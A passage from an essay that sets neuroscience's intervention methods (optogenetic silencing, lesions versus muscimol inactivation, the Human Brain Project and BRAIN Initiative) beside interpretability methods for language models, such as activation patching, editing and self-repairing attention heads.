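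Silencing also spreads well beyond the light. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, compared eight silencing methods in awake mice, recording with electrodes at various distances from the beam. The intensity of blue light fell by half within 0.135 millimetres to the side. But a method that cut firing by 90% at the centre typically still had half that effect more than a millimetre away, in a brain only about 10 millimetres long.

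Silencing one patch of cortex also quiets its neighbours, because cortical neurons excite one another and the neighbours lose input. Li and colleagues found evidence against stray light as the explanation. Orange light filled 28 times the volume that blue light did, yet silenced an area of about the same size. Neurons 2 millimetres away also went quiet about 10 milliseconds later than those at the centre. Using a virus to confine ChR2 to a small patch of inhibitory neurons reduced the radius of silencing to about 0.5 millimetres. When the light went off, firing overshot its normal level, by more than 30% after four seconds of silencing. An animal's behaviour just after the light goes off may therefore reflect this rebound.

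The most awkward problem arose at nerve terminals, where neurons release their chemical signals. Researchers often shine light on terminals to block one of a neuron's connections without silencing the rest of the cell. In 2011, Boyden wrote that the acidity changes caused by proton pumps were well within a neuron's safe range. But Mahn and colleagues, in *Biophysical constraints of optogenetic inhibition at presynaptic terminals*, found that sustained use of archaerhodopsin increased the spontaneous release of transmitter. The pump moves protons out of the terminal, making it less acidic. This lets in calcium, which triggers release.

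*Archaerhodopsin Selectively and Reversibly Silences Synaptic Transmission through Altered pH* (2016) reports that a pump of the same kind weakened transmission between two parts of the hippocampus by 55%, while light without the pump had almost no effect. The 2016 study measured the response to a deliberate stimulus, whereas the increase that Mahn and colleagues found was in release without one. The two results are compatible because a terminal can transmit fewer of its neuron's spikes and still release more transmitter between them.

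Chloride channels can also backfire at terminals. An open chloride channel pulls the voltage towards a value set by the concentrations of chloride on either side of the membrane. At body temperature, this is

E = 61.5 mV × log₁₀(chloride inside / chloride outside)

If the chloride concentration is 120 units outside a neuron and 6 inside the cell body, the chloride reversal potential, E, is about −80 millivolts, far below a typical firing threshold of around −50. If a terminal contains 24 units, E is −43 millivolts there, and opening the channel can excite it. These concentrations are illustrative, but *Targeting light-gated chloride channels to neuronal somatodendritic domain reduces their excitatory effect* (2018) found that in cortical neurons the channels suppressed spikes in the cell body and triggered release at the terminals.

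These findings changed what a careful experiment needs. *Principles of designing interpretable optogenetic behavior experiments* (2015) had already warned that heat and light can affect cells directly. The main safeguard is a group of animals that receive the same virus and the same light but make only a fluorescent marker. This control shows the effect of heat, but researchers must also record at a distance from the light to see whether silencing has spread. Engineers have also modified chloride channels to stay near the cell body, and *A photoswitchable GPCR-based opsin for presynaptic inhibition* describes a protein designed to silence terminals. Knowledge has mostly accumulated, as researchers checked optogenetics with an older tool, the electrode, and used what they learned to build better versions. But if a published experiment lacked the right control, readers can't tell from it how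 much of the effect came from heat.

### Activity the brain would not produce

Even with perfect controls, a flash of light usually makes many neurons fire together, which they might never do naturally. Mehrdad Jazayeri of MIT, interviewed in the Simons Foundation's *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain*, gives the example of neuron A, which is normally quiet when neuron B is active. If an experimenter drives both at once and the animal behaves strangely, it is hard to infer anything about the normal brain. We can picture the activity of a hundred neurons as a point in a hundred-dimensional space, with natural activity confined to a limited region. The further a perturbation pushes activity outside that region, the less it reveals about how the brain normally works. Jazayeri concludes that researchers should record what neurons do naturally before perturbing them.

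Holographic stimulation partly answers this objection. A device shapes a laser beam into many small spots and aims each at a chosen neuron. The protein has to absorb two photons at almost the same moment, which rarely happens outside the focus, so neighbouring cells are mostly unaffected. In *Cortical layer-specific critical dynamics triggering perception* (2019), Marshel and colleagues trained mice to distinguish stripes of different orientations and used imaging to find the neurons that responded most strongly to each orientation. When they stimulated the neurons for one orientation, the mice responded as if they had seen those stripes. The activity that spread through the cortex also resembled the activity that real stripes produced.

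That similarity makes the result easier to interpret than the effect of a flash across a whole region. But researchers must first identify the right cells, and they may still get the timing of the spikes wrong. Heat is also a concern, because stimulating many cells this way takes a lot of laser power, as Picot, Dominguez and colleagues note in *Temperature Rise under Two-Photon Optogenetic Brain Stimulation*.

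Medical use has advanced furthest in the eye, which light can reach without an implanted fibre. In 2016, doctors began a trial of Pan's approach, giving blind people the channelrhodopsin gene. In their 2025 review, Duan and colleagues single out one clinical result, a blind patient who partly regained his sight in 2021 with a version of channelrhodopsin that responds to redder light. For now, optogenetics is far more important as a laboratory tool than as a treatment.

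### Patching a network into an unnatural state

Activation patching and steering have none of the physical problems of optogenetics. A researcher can change one number in a network without heating anything or disturbing neighbouring units, and can repeat the run exactly, so any later change in the network must come from the intervention. But the intervention can still put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Setting a unit to zero may give later layers a value they never received in training, and strong steering, as in Golden Gate Claude, can push a feature far above its usual range. Patching uses a value from a real run, but may combine it with values that never occur with it, as in Jazayeri's example of neurons A and B.

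Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead researchers who patch a direction in activation space rather than a whole component. A network with three units is enough to show the problem. Units A and C copy the input, B is always zero, and the output is 2B + C. The output therefore equals the input, and A has no influence on it. Now run the network on an input of 1 and patch in activations from a run on an input of 3:

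| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, A patched | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, B patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1, direction A + B patched | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The last row patches the direction that weights A and B equally. The average of A and B is 0.5 in one run and 1.5 in the other, so the patch adds 1 to both A and B. The output becomes 3, as it would if the input had changed. C normally carries the input's value to the output, but the patch doesn't change C. Instead, it uses the difference in A, which has no effect on the output, to switch on B, which is never active in normal use. A researcher might wrongly conclude from the result that the patched direction carries the input's value to the output.

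Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They don't reject patching, but they want additional evidence that the network normally uses the direction. In the example, patching A and B separately would expose the problem, because neither has any effect alone.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion too broadly, because their definition also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the illusions found in real language models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their patches. The three-unit example holds either way, since anyone can check the arithmetic. It shows that a successful patch isn't proof, but not how often such patches mislead people in practice.

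### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If an intervention shows where a network stores a fact, that should also be the best place to change it. To find that place, researchers give a model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and add noise to the numbers that represent "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations at one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, they infer that the layer helps recall the fact. An influential editing method changed weights in the layers this procedure pointed to.

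Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the size of a layer's effect in the restoration test barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Edits often succeeded in layers where the test had found little effect. Which layer they edited was a much better predictor. One possible reason is that information about the Eiffel Tower passes through many layers on its way to the answer, so an edit can redirect it at a layer where the fact isn't stored.

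The Transmitter applies the same concern to neuroscience, where researchers commonly conclude that neurons are responsible for a function if stimulating or silencing them changes it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch strengthened the case against this inference in language models. They searched for the best edit at each location and found that edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as changing the whole model.

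Knowing where a mechanism is can still be useful. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished components that look up a fact from components that merely have a large effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components were harder to reverse with further training and held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in a different format. A test that checks only whether the answer changes would miss this difference.

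## The Human Brain Project and the BRAIN Initiative (2013 to 2026)

The first optogenetic tools came from individual laboratories, and the Neuropixels consortium had $5.5 million to spend. In 2013, the European Union and the United States each announced a brain programme that would spend more than a hundred times that amount. Europe's Human Brain Project became known for its promise to simulate the whole human brain in a computer. The American BRAIN Initiative (Brain Research Through Advancing Innovative Neurotechnologies) paid many groups to build instruments and catalogue the brain's cells. Neuroscientists publicly revolted against the European project, and it ended in 2023 without producing the simulation. The two programmes differed in money, management and what they had promised as well as in approach, so it is hard to test the usual conclusion that building tools works better than simulating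 the brain.

### A brain in a supercomputer

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, began the Blue Brain Project with IBM in 2005 to simulate a column of rat cortex containing about 100,000 neurons. In a 2009 talk, he proposed simulating the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*. He also suggested that the simulation might be conscious and could help discover drugs and replace some animal experiments.

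His bottom-up approach was to model individual neurons in detail, connect them as in a real brain, and see what behaviour emerges. The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) explains why this is difficult. Modellers can't start from atoms, because a single neuron contains about 100 trillion of them, but if they start from whole neurons they may leave out something essential. They also lacked data on how neurons connect and how those connections change. Even with one number for the strength of each synapse, they would have had 100 trillion numbers to set, and nobody had measured more than a tiny fraction of them.

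The European Commission chose the project through a new "flagship" scheme, which it had designed partly to help European industry catch up in computing. In January 2013, a jury of 25 experts picked the brain project and a project to develop graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, from six finalists. Most of the jurors were not neuroscientists, and the Commission kept their names secret.

Each flagship had a headline budget of €1 billion over ten years, but much of the Human Brain Project's funding was not yet secured. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, put the Commission's share for the core team at about €430 million. Most of the rest had to come from researchers who would raise money from their own national agencies and then apply to join, on terms set by the project's managers.

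The grant proposal was more cautious than Markram's talk. It aimed to build a shared computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain", as quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024). Participants who later defended the project as infrastructure could therefore point to the proposal, although the simulation had attracted most of the attention.

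### The revolt of 2014

The project started in October 2013. Within months, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee drew up plans for a second phase that dropped the cognitive neuroscience programme along with 18 laboratories. They also planned to end research on monkeys and reduce other experimental work.

On 7 July 2014, neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. They called the project's approach too narrow and its consortium inflexible and badly governed, and asked for a transparent review. If the review couldn't fix these problems, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers instead. They pledged not to apply for the partnering projects, which were meant to provide about half the budget. More than 800 scientists eventually signed, including Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who won a Nobel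 Prize that autumn.

New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter* reported that the project's members were "saddened" by the letter because it divided the field, and that they invited the signatories to discuss their concerns. Some supporters compared the project to the Human Genome Project, which had also faced early criticism from biologists. Frégnac and Laurent rejected the comparison because the genome project had a well-defined goal and mostly technical obstacles. The brain project lacked a detailed wiring map to guide its simulations and, in their view, had no biological hypotheses to test. Laurent had signed the letter, but he and Frégnac had both initially joined the project, so they weren't simply opponents of large collaborations.

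The project's board agreed to mediation that autumn. In March 2015, a committee of 27 scientists sided with the critics on almost every point, with two dissenters. The committee judged the project "overly ambitious in relation to the simulation of the whole human brain". It also found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, and that the board's decisions had benefited some members' own projects. Markram reported to the advisory boards and sat on all of them. But the committee supported the computing platforms and wanted the project to continue with fewer, more concrete goals.

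By then the board had voted to dissolve the three-person executive committee. A 22-member governing board replaced the committee, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*, and cognitive neuroscience returned to the core programme.

### What the European project left behind

The project received €607 million in the end, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. (Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding, but the project's own final report, the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, includes partners' contributions in the figure.)

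The Human Brain Project's main product is EBRAINS, an online platform where researchers can find brain data, run simulations and use supercomputers. When the project ended, EBRAINS had more than 1,000 datasets and about 8,500 returning users at nearly 1,500 institutions. Its best-known resource is a three-dimensional atlas of about 200 brain structures, made from the brains of people who had died. While building the atlas, researchers identified six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. The project also opened two computers with brain-inspired hardware, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, to outside users.

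Some of the simulation work survived on a smaller scale. One group produced a model of part of the hippocampus with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Another builds simplified models of individual patients' brains from their scans, to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin. A trial of this method enrolled 356 patients at 11 French hospitals, but its results weren't yet available when Pipa and colleagues completed their assessment in July 2024. Viktor Jirsa, who helped start the trial and sat on the project's board, said he couldn't have done it without EBRAINS.

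Participants disagree about how much the project achieved. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director from 2016 to 2023, says in EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* that the project aimed to change how neuroscience is done in the age of digital tools, and that it succeeded. Yves Frégnac, who remained a member despite his criticism, said in 2023, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who left after signing the open letter, thought that ten years should have produced a conceptual breakthrough.

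Pipa and colleagues side with Amunts and credit the project with a "transformative impact" on several fields. They wrote their assessment for the European Commission, which had paid for much of the project, and much of their evidence is counts. For example, the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions using EBRAINS or contributing to it. High use shows that the platform is convenient, but not that its users have learned anything they couldn't have learned elsewhere. Jirsa's trial is better evidence, if his account of it is right. The Commission evidently saw some value in the platform, because after rejecting one application for funding in 2023, it granted EBRAINS €38 million to continue until 2026.

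### Tools and a cell inventory first

President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in April 2013 and called it "the next great American project". American neuroscientists also worried about vague goals and about losing money for other research. But US officials put the plan on hold and asked a panel of 15 experts to define it through public workshops. After a year, the panel chose to focus on new tools to monitor, measure and stimulate the brain. Research groups would compete for grants under the usual peer review, so the programme didn't depend on one person's theory.

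Its largest current programmes follow from that choice. One catalogues the brain's cell types, another develops ways to reach chosen types, and a third maps the brain's wiring. A newer programme measures behaviour alongside brain activity. The initiative has also paid for eight public data archives since 2017. NIMH's *BRAIN Initiative*, a plan to renew that funding, reports that they hold thousands of datasets and nearly 14 petabytes of data.

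The money comes from two sources. Congress gives a base amount each year through the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, added amounts fixed in advance for each year until 2026. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* and, for 2026, from the Society for Neuroscience (2026).

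| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 |

The total budget fell by 53% between 2023 and 2025, mainly because Congress cut the base by $238 million in 2023 and did not restore it when the Cures Act money later fell on schedule. The cut did little visible damage at the time because the Cures Act money rose by $298 million that year, so the total still went up. If the base had stayed at $468 million, the 2025 budget would have been $559 million instead of $321 million.

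The Cures Act money has run out. If base funding stays at about $234 million in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the initiative will have roughly a third of its 2023 budget. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked Congress to restore the base to $468 million.

The budget also now pays for fewer new projects, because NIH has to fund some multi-year grants entirely in their first year. Senator Tammy Baldwin blamed this policy for a 22% drop in new research grants across NIH, according to *NIH director testifies on staff turnover, funding cuts before Senate committee* in Becker's Hospital Review. Applicants also have less time to prepare proposals. One recent BRAIN call allowed about a month, which a former grant recipient called "crazy" in The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines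 at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026).

### Has the American programme produced understanding?

Frégnac and Laurent argued that neither simulations nor big data produce understanding without hypotheses and experiments to test them. They were writing about the European project, but the same objection applies to a 14-petabyte archive. Urai and colleagues made a related complaint, that large recordings have rarely been enough to choose between theories of the mammalian brain.

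John Ngai, who directs the BRAIN Initiative, defends gathering data before there are hypotheses to test. He argues that large science projects needn't be moonshots, especially when nobody knows the steps towards the main goal. This is a reasonable argument for starting with tools, though it doesn't guarantee that understanding will follow. After more than a decade, the initiative has given researchers better tools and more data, but it is much harder to name a theory of the brain that those data have settled.

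The initiative paid for many of the things that Frégnac and Laurent said a simulation would need, such as a wiring map and well-organised databases. If they were right, 2013 was too early for Markram's billion-euro project, but a later simulation might succeed by using the tool builders' data. The American programme's success therefore doesn't show that simulating a brain is a bad idea.

### Goal, governance or money?

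The BRAIN Initiative also had much more money. Its budgets for 2022 to 2026 total about $2.45 billion, around four times what the Human Brain Project received over its ten years. It should therefore have produced more, even if both approaches yielded equally good science per dollar.

Bad governance explains much of the revolt. The graphene flagship had the same funder and roughly the same budget, but its leaders shared power widely and it caused little controversy. It also had an easier goal, because its researchers were developing uses for a material they already had, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of governance. The Human Brain Project replaced its leadership in 2015 and ran for eight more years, but it still didn't simulate a human brain. Rainer Goebel, a member of the mediation team who later led part of the project, said in Science|Business' *Rethink for Human Brain Project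 as it enters the final phase* that a simulation built up from the smallest components can't easily scale to a whole brain. Better management from the start might have prevented the boycott, but the project would probably still have missed its main goal.

The groups' independence mattered more than their number. The Human Brain Project involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions, but in 2014 three people could still plan to drop a whole branch of neuroscience. In the BRAIN Initiative, one group's idea can fail without stopping the other groups' work. The groups do share a funder, though, so their scientific diversity could not protect them when Congress let the budget fall by half.

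Finally, partial progress counted for more in the American programme. An inventory of half the brain's cell types is useful to anyone who studies those types, whereas half a simulated brain falls short of what Markram had promised. After 2015, the European project adopted goals that it could partly achieve, and it did quite well by that standard. Some of the difference in reputation therefore comes from what each programme told the public at the start. But Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who wasn't part of the European project, doubts that it would have received funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

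### One large bet or many smaller ones

If Markram had succeeded completely, neuroscientists would have had a running copy of a brain in which they could read and change every value. Interpretability researchers already have that kind of access to their networks and still have to work out what the networks are doing. Markram's critics had similarly argued that an atom-by-atom copy of a computer would reveal little about its software. The closest equivalent of Markram's ambition in interpretability is full reverse engineering, which means explaining everything a large model computes.

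In an online debate about interpretability, a sceptic asked why anyone should expect to reverse-engineer very large networks when the Human Brain Project had failed to do so with brains. An interpretability researcher replied, in what he called an off-the-cuff answer, that his field has several advantages the project lacked. Researchers have full access to a network, can watch it change throughout training, and can practise on small networks built for the purpose. He also suspected that the brain project was more ambitious, since it seemed to aim for very detailed predictions. But he accepted that the difficulty of understanding brains is some evidence that networks will be difficult too. The advantages he listed remove the shortage of data that held back Markram's simulation, but researchers still need the kind of hypotheses that Frégnac and Laurent found missing.

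If full reverse engineering fails, its value will depend on what else the researchers built. The European project's atlas remains useful because human brains will have much the same anatomy in 2050. A half-finished account of one language model may lose most of its value when the developer replaces that model, unless the methods also work on its successor. This risk favours smaller tool projects even more strongly than the history of neuroscience does, and some interpretability teams have already turned to more practical goals. But many small projects could produce tools that nobody has checked against each other. The BRAIN Initiative paid for common archives as well as competing laboratories, and a collection of small interpretability projects would need something similar.

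## Acute inactivation, permanent lesions and compensation (2015 to 2026)

The BRAIN Initiative set out to give researchers better ways of changing brain activity, but researchers still have to interpret the effects of those changes. They usually infer that if silencing an area stops a behaviour, the area helps to produce it. In 2015, a Harvard laboratory showed that rats can lose a learned skill when a drug briefly silences part of their motor cortex, yet keep the skill when that part is permanently destroyed. Nearly the opposite problem arises in language models, where removing a component that clearly contributes to an answer often makes little difference to the answer.

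### A skill that outlasts its brain area

Bence Ölveczky's laboratory trains rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, for a drink of water. Over about a month, each rat develops its own sequence of movements to fill the gap and repeats it almost identically every time. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) reports that trained rats with motor cortex lesions performed exactly as they had before, although Ölveczky, like nearly everyone in the field, had assumed that the motor cortex produced such skills. Untrained rats with the same lesions could not learn the task.

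The team discovered the conflict with temporary silencing by accident. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, they had been injecting rats with muscimol, which temporarily shuts neurons off, and the rats could no longer do the task. During one injection, Ölveczky damaged a rat's motor cortex, so he decided to destroy that part completely to see whether the result was the same. Ten days later, without any practice, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

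Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, made the comparison systematically. They injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side opposite the dominant paw, and injected saline on alternate days as a control. Each test began 90 minutes after the injection and lasted only ten minutes, so the rats had little chance to compensate. After muscimol, the rats timed far fewer presses correctly, and their paws no longer followed the usual path. Two rats that received larger doses managed only a few single presses and earned no water.

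Rats with lesions, by contrast, performed normally when the team first tested them, 5 to 10 days after surgery. The injections did more harm even though they affected less tissue. The lesions covered more than 23 cubic millimetres, while in other laboratories, injections of ten times the volume the team used had affected only about 4 to 14 cubic millimetres.

Exciting the motor cortex also disrupted the learned sequence. In five other rats, the team used optogenetics to activate it on about 30% of trials, starting at the first press. Even a 50-millisecond flash was enough, although the light didn't make a resting rat move.

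### What happened downstream in zebra finches

Nobody had mapped the circuits behind the rats' skill, so the team turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are well known. An adult male sings one courtship song with very little variation. A region called HVC is thought to set the song's timing, and a smaller region, Nif, sends HVC excitatory signals.

Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. When the birds began singing again two days later, their songs were much the same as before. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif instead. They sang within about 20 minutes, but produced the formless sounds of a young bird just starting to learn, or of an adult that has lost HVC. The same dose injected a fraction of a millimetre above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the formless song probably wasn't caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

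An earlier study had silenced Nif temporarily and found no obvious change in the song. Otchy and colleagues discount that result because they doubt how much drug those birds received, and they saw severe effects in all their own birds. Their argument is reasonable, but a replication by another laboratory would be stronger evidence.

Birds don't sing for a day or two after most brain surgery, which could have hidden an early problem in the birds with lesions. To see those first hours, the team implanted electrodes in 11 birds, let them recover, and then destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while the bird was singing. They recorded from HVC throughout. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's background activity dropped sharply and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, the share of the deficit remaining after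 *t* hours was

e^(−t / 3.4)

which is 37% after 3.4 hours and 3% after 12. The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first attempts were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal. By the third, HVC's activity during the song differed from the original pattern by no more than such recordings usually drift. The initial change in HVC was greater in birds that had lost more of Nif, which suggests that the missing input caused it, rather than the shock of the current.

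A computer model showed how HVC might recover without practice. In the model, HVC is a chain of neurons, each exciting the next, and Nif provides extra excitation to each one. Without Nif's input, many neurons no longer reach their firing threshold, so activity moves along the chain more slowly and often stops before the end. Each neuron then gradually lowers its threshold until it fires as often as it used to, a form of self-correction called homeostasis. The model predicts that songs will slow down and break off early before returning to normal, as the real songs did. Otchy and colleagues accept that other mechanisms could explain the recovery.

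### Disruption or takeover?

A deficit that fades after a lesion has two common explanations. The lost area may have performed the function until other areas took over, or it may never have performed it, and its sudden loss disrupted the areas that did. Neuroscientists used to see the first possibility as the main weakness of lesion studies, and temporary silencing as the remedy, because silencing gives the brain no time to adapt. But the finches show that temporary silencing can impair a behavior even when the silenced area isn't needed for it.

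Practice helps distinguish the explanations, because an area that takes over a skill normally has to learn it. The rats and finches recovered without practicing after the lesion, and each regained its own version of the skill. A rat that had to start again would probably settle on a different sequence. In the finches, the researchers also recorded the downstream area failing and recovering. They had no such recordings in the rats, so the case for downstream disruption is weaker there.

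Another test is to silence the area suspected of taking over. Sato and colleagues, in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, repeatedly silenced one side of a frontal area while mice made eye movements towards a visual target. On the first day, the mice had trouble moving their eyes towards the opposite side. After several days of silencing, the problem had mostly gone, and neurons on the untouched side had changed which movements they responded to. Silencing both sides eliminated the recovered movements, as expected if the other side had taken over.

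Sometimes another brain region can already perform the function of the one that is lost. *Methods matter*, a primer on permanent and reversible interference techniques, describes two regions that can each trigger rapid eye movements in primates through direct connections to the brainstem. Permanent loss of either region alone causes only a temporary deficit, while loss of both causes a lasting one. Someone who removed only one of them might conclude that it was unimportant.

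Otchy and colleagues distinguish *permissive* areas from *instructive* ones. A permissive area must be active for a behaviour to happen normally in the short term, but it supplies none of the information that shapes it. An instructive area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. In these terms, Nif is permissive for an adult bird's song, although young birds seem to need it to learn their song.

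Permanent silencing can also reveal a connection that is needed to learn a skill but not to perform it. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) used the same lever task and a toxin that permanently stops chosen neurons from releasing transmitter. They targeted two inputs to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that the rats need for this skill. Silencing the input from the motor cortex had no effect on trained rats, but it impaired learning in untrained ones. Normal rats needed about 18,600 trials to master the task, while the silenced rats failed to master it in 30,000, and some still hadn't after 60,000. Silencing the input from the thalamus, a relay region in the middle of the brain, destroyed the skill in trained rats and stopped them from relearning it.

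The method silenced only about half of the targeted cortical neurons, and the review *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that a surviving part of an area may be enough to support a behaviour. The lack of effect in trained rats would therefore mean little by itself. But the same partial silencing prevented learning, and complete lesions of the motor cortex had also spared the trained skill.

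Some researchers think the choice of task matters more than the method of silencing. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that silencing the cortex stopped animals from reaching for a food pellet. It argues that a reach has to end at an exact place, whereas the lever task mainly requires good timing. It also notes that the one rat in the lesion study that aimed precisely at the lever got worse after losing its motor cortex. The cortex may well be necessary for reaching, but Otchy and colleagues compared silencing with lesions on a single task, so a difference between tasks can't explain their result.

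Recovery doesn't always mean that the lost part was unimportant, either. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC itself. The birds' songs were disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned nearly to the original. The slow recovery suggests that the circuit had to do more than adjust to a lost input. Some of the activity in HVC stayed abnormal even after the songs recovered, which shows that a circuit can regain its output without returning to its earlier state.

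### One hemisphere or both

Brief silencing can also show whether a system holds information in more than one place. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that had to briefly remember a planned movement before making it. Neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain fire differently depending on the plan. When the team briefly silenced one side, the pattern there quickly returned afterwards, but it didn't when they silenced both sides, so the side that had stayed active must have restored the other. In mice whose main connection between the hemispheres had been cut, each side could hold the plan on its own.

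Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, measured this by recording both sides at once. Their mice felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds and licked left or right depending on where it had been. On normal trials, neurons' firing rates differed between planned left and right licks by an average of 2.87 spikes a second. After brief silencing of one side, the difference had returned to 2.24 by the end of the wait, or 78% of normal. The mice chose correctly on 77.3% of these trials, compared with 83.9% of normal ones.

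The mice differed widely, which the averages did not show. In some, each side kept the plan while the other was silenced. In others, which recovered poorly, silencing the left side also erased the plan on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. When Chen and colleagues trained another group to use their left whiskers, the right side became dominant instead. Both sides normally carried the same information in all these animals, so a second copy protected the plan only if it could persist without the first.

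*Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* explains that if several areas hold a choice independently, the others will soon correct one that has been disturbed, but if one area controls the rest, disturbing it will shift the whole network. The superior colliculus, a region in the midbrain, behaved more like a controlling area, since briefly disturbing it could bias activity in the frontal cortex even after the disturbance had ended.

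### Backup heads in language models

Language models contain *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Each head adds its output to the running list of numbers for a word, and the final list determines the score of every possible next word. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this work as a standard example of a circuit built from interacting heads.

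In this circuit, a few "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence and raise its score. When Wang and colleagues ablated these heads, the model still often answered correctly. Other heads, which normally contributed little, had begun copying the name instead. The team called them backup name movers.

McGrath and colleagues reported something similar in 2023 after ablating whole attention layers, and called it the "hydra effect", after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The model had been trained without dropout, so the effect could not have come from that training method, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so teaches it to cope with missing pieces.

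In 2024, Rushing and Nanda measured this *self-repair* in several families of models by ablating single heads on ordinary text. It occurred in every family, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the later layers overcorrected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several pathways are each sufficient to produce a behaviour. That description fits a backup that restores the whole answer, but it is too strong for most of the partial repair that Rushing and Nanda measured.

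### Direct and total effects

A head's *direct effect* is the change in the answer's score when researchers remove the head's contribution but hold all later components at their original values. Its *total effect* is the change when the later components are free to respond. The difference between the two is the amount of self-repair:

self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the correct answer's score:

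| | Head | Later layers | Everything else | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Head ablated, later layers held fixed | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Head ablated, later layers free | 0 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 6.4 |

The direct effect is 2.0 but the total effect is 0.6, because the later layers make up 1.4, or 70% of the loss. A researcher who ranked heads by total effect might overlook this one, although it supplies more than a quarter of the score in normal use. The total effect is still the right number for predicting what deleting the head will do.

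Some self-repair happens without a backup head. Before a model calculates its scores, it rescales the final list of numbers to a standard size. In a simplified case, the list has 3 units in the direction that favours the correct answer, 2 of them from the head, and 4 units in an unrelated direction. Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the score after rescaling is 3/5, or 0.6. Without the head, the length falls to √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12, so the score is 1/4.12, or about 0.24, instead of the 0.20 it would be if the model still divided by 5. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling accounts for part of the self-repair in real models.

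Hu and colleagues compare self-repair with the finch experiments because in both, an intervention's effect depends partly on how the rest of the system responds. But HVC's response made the loss of Nif look more important than it was, while later layers make the loss of a head look less important. In a network, researchers can separate the direct effect of removing a head from the later layers' response by holding those layers fixed. Otchy and colleagues could not hold HVC fixed while they silenced Nif, and had to wait for it to recover.

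### What to put in a component's place

When researchers ablate a component, they must choose what value it passes to later layers, and the choice can change the result. They can use zero, the component's average output, or its output on another input chosen at random (*resampled ablation*). In 2024, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that least harms the model's performance.

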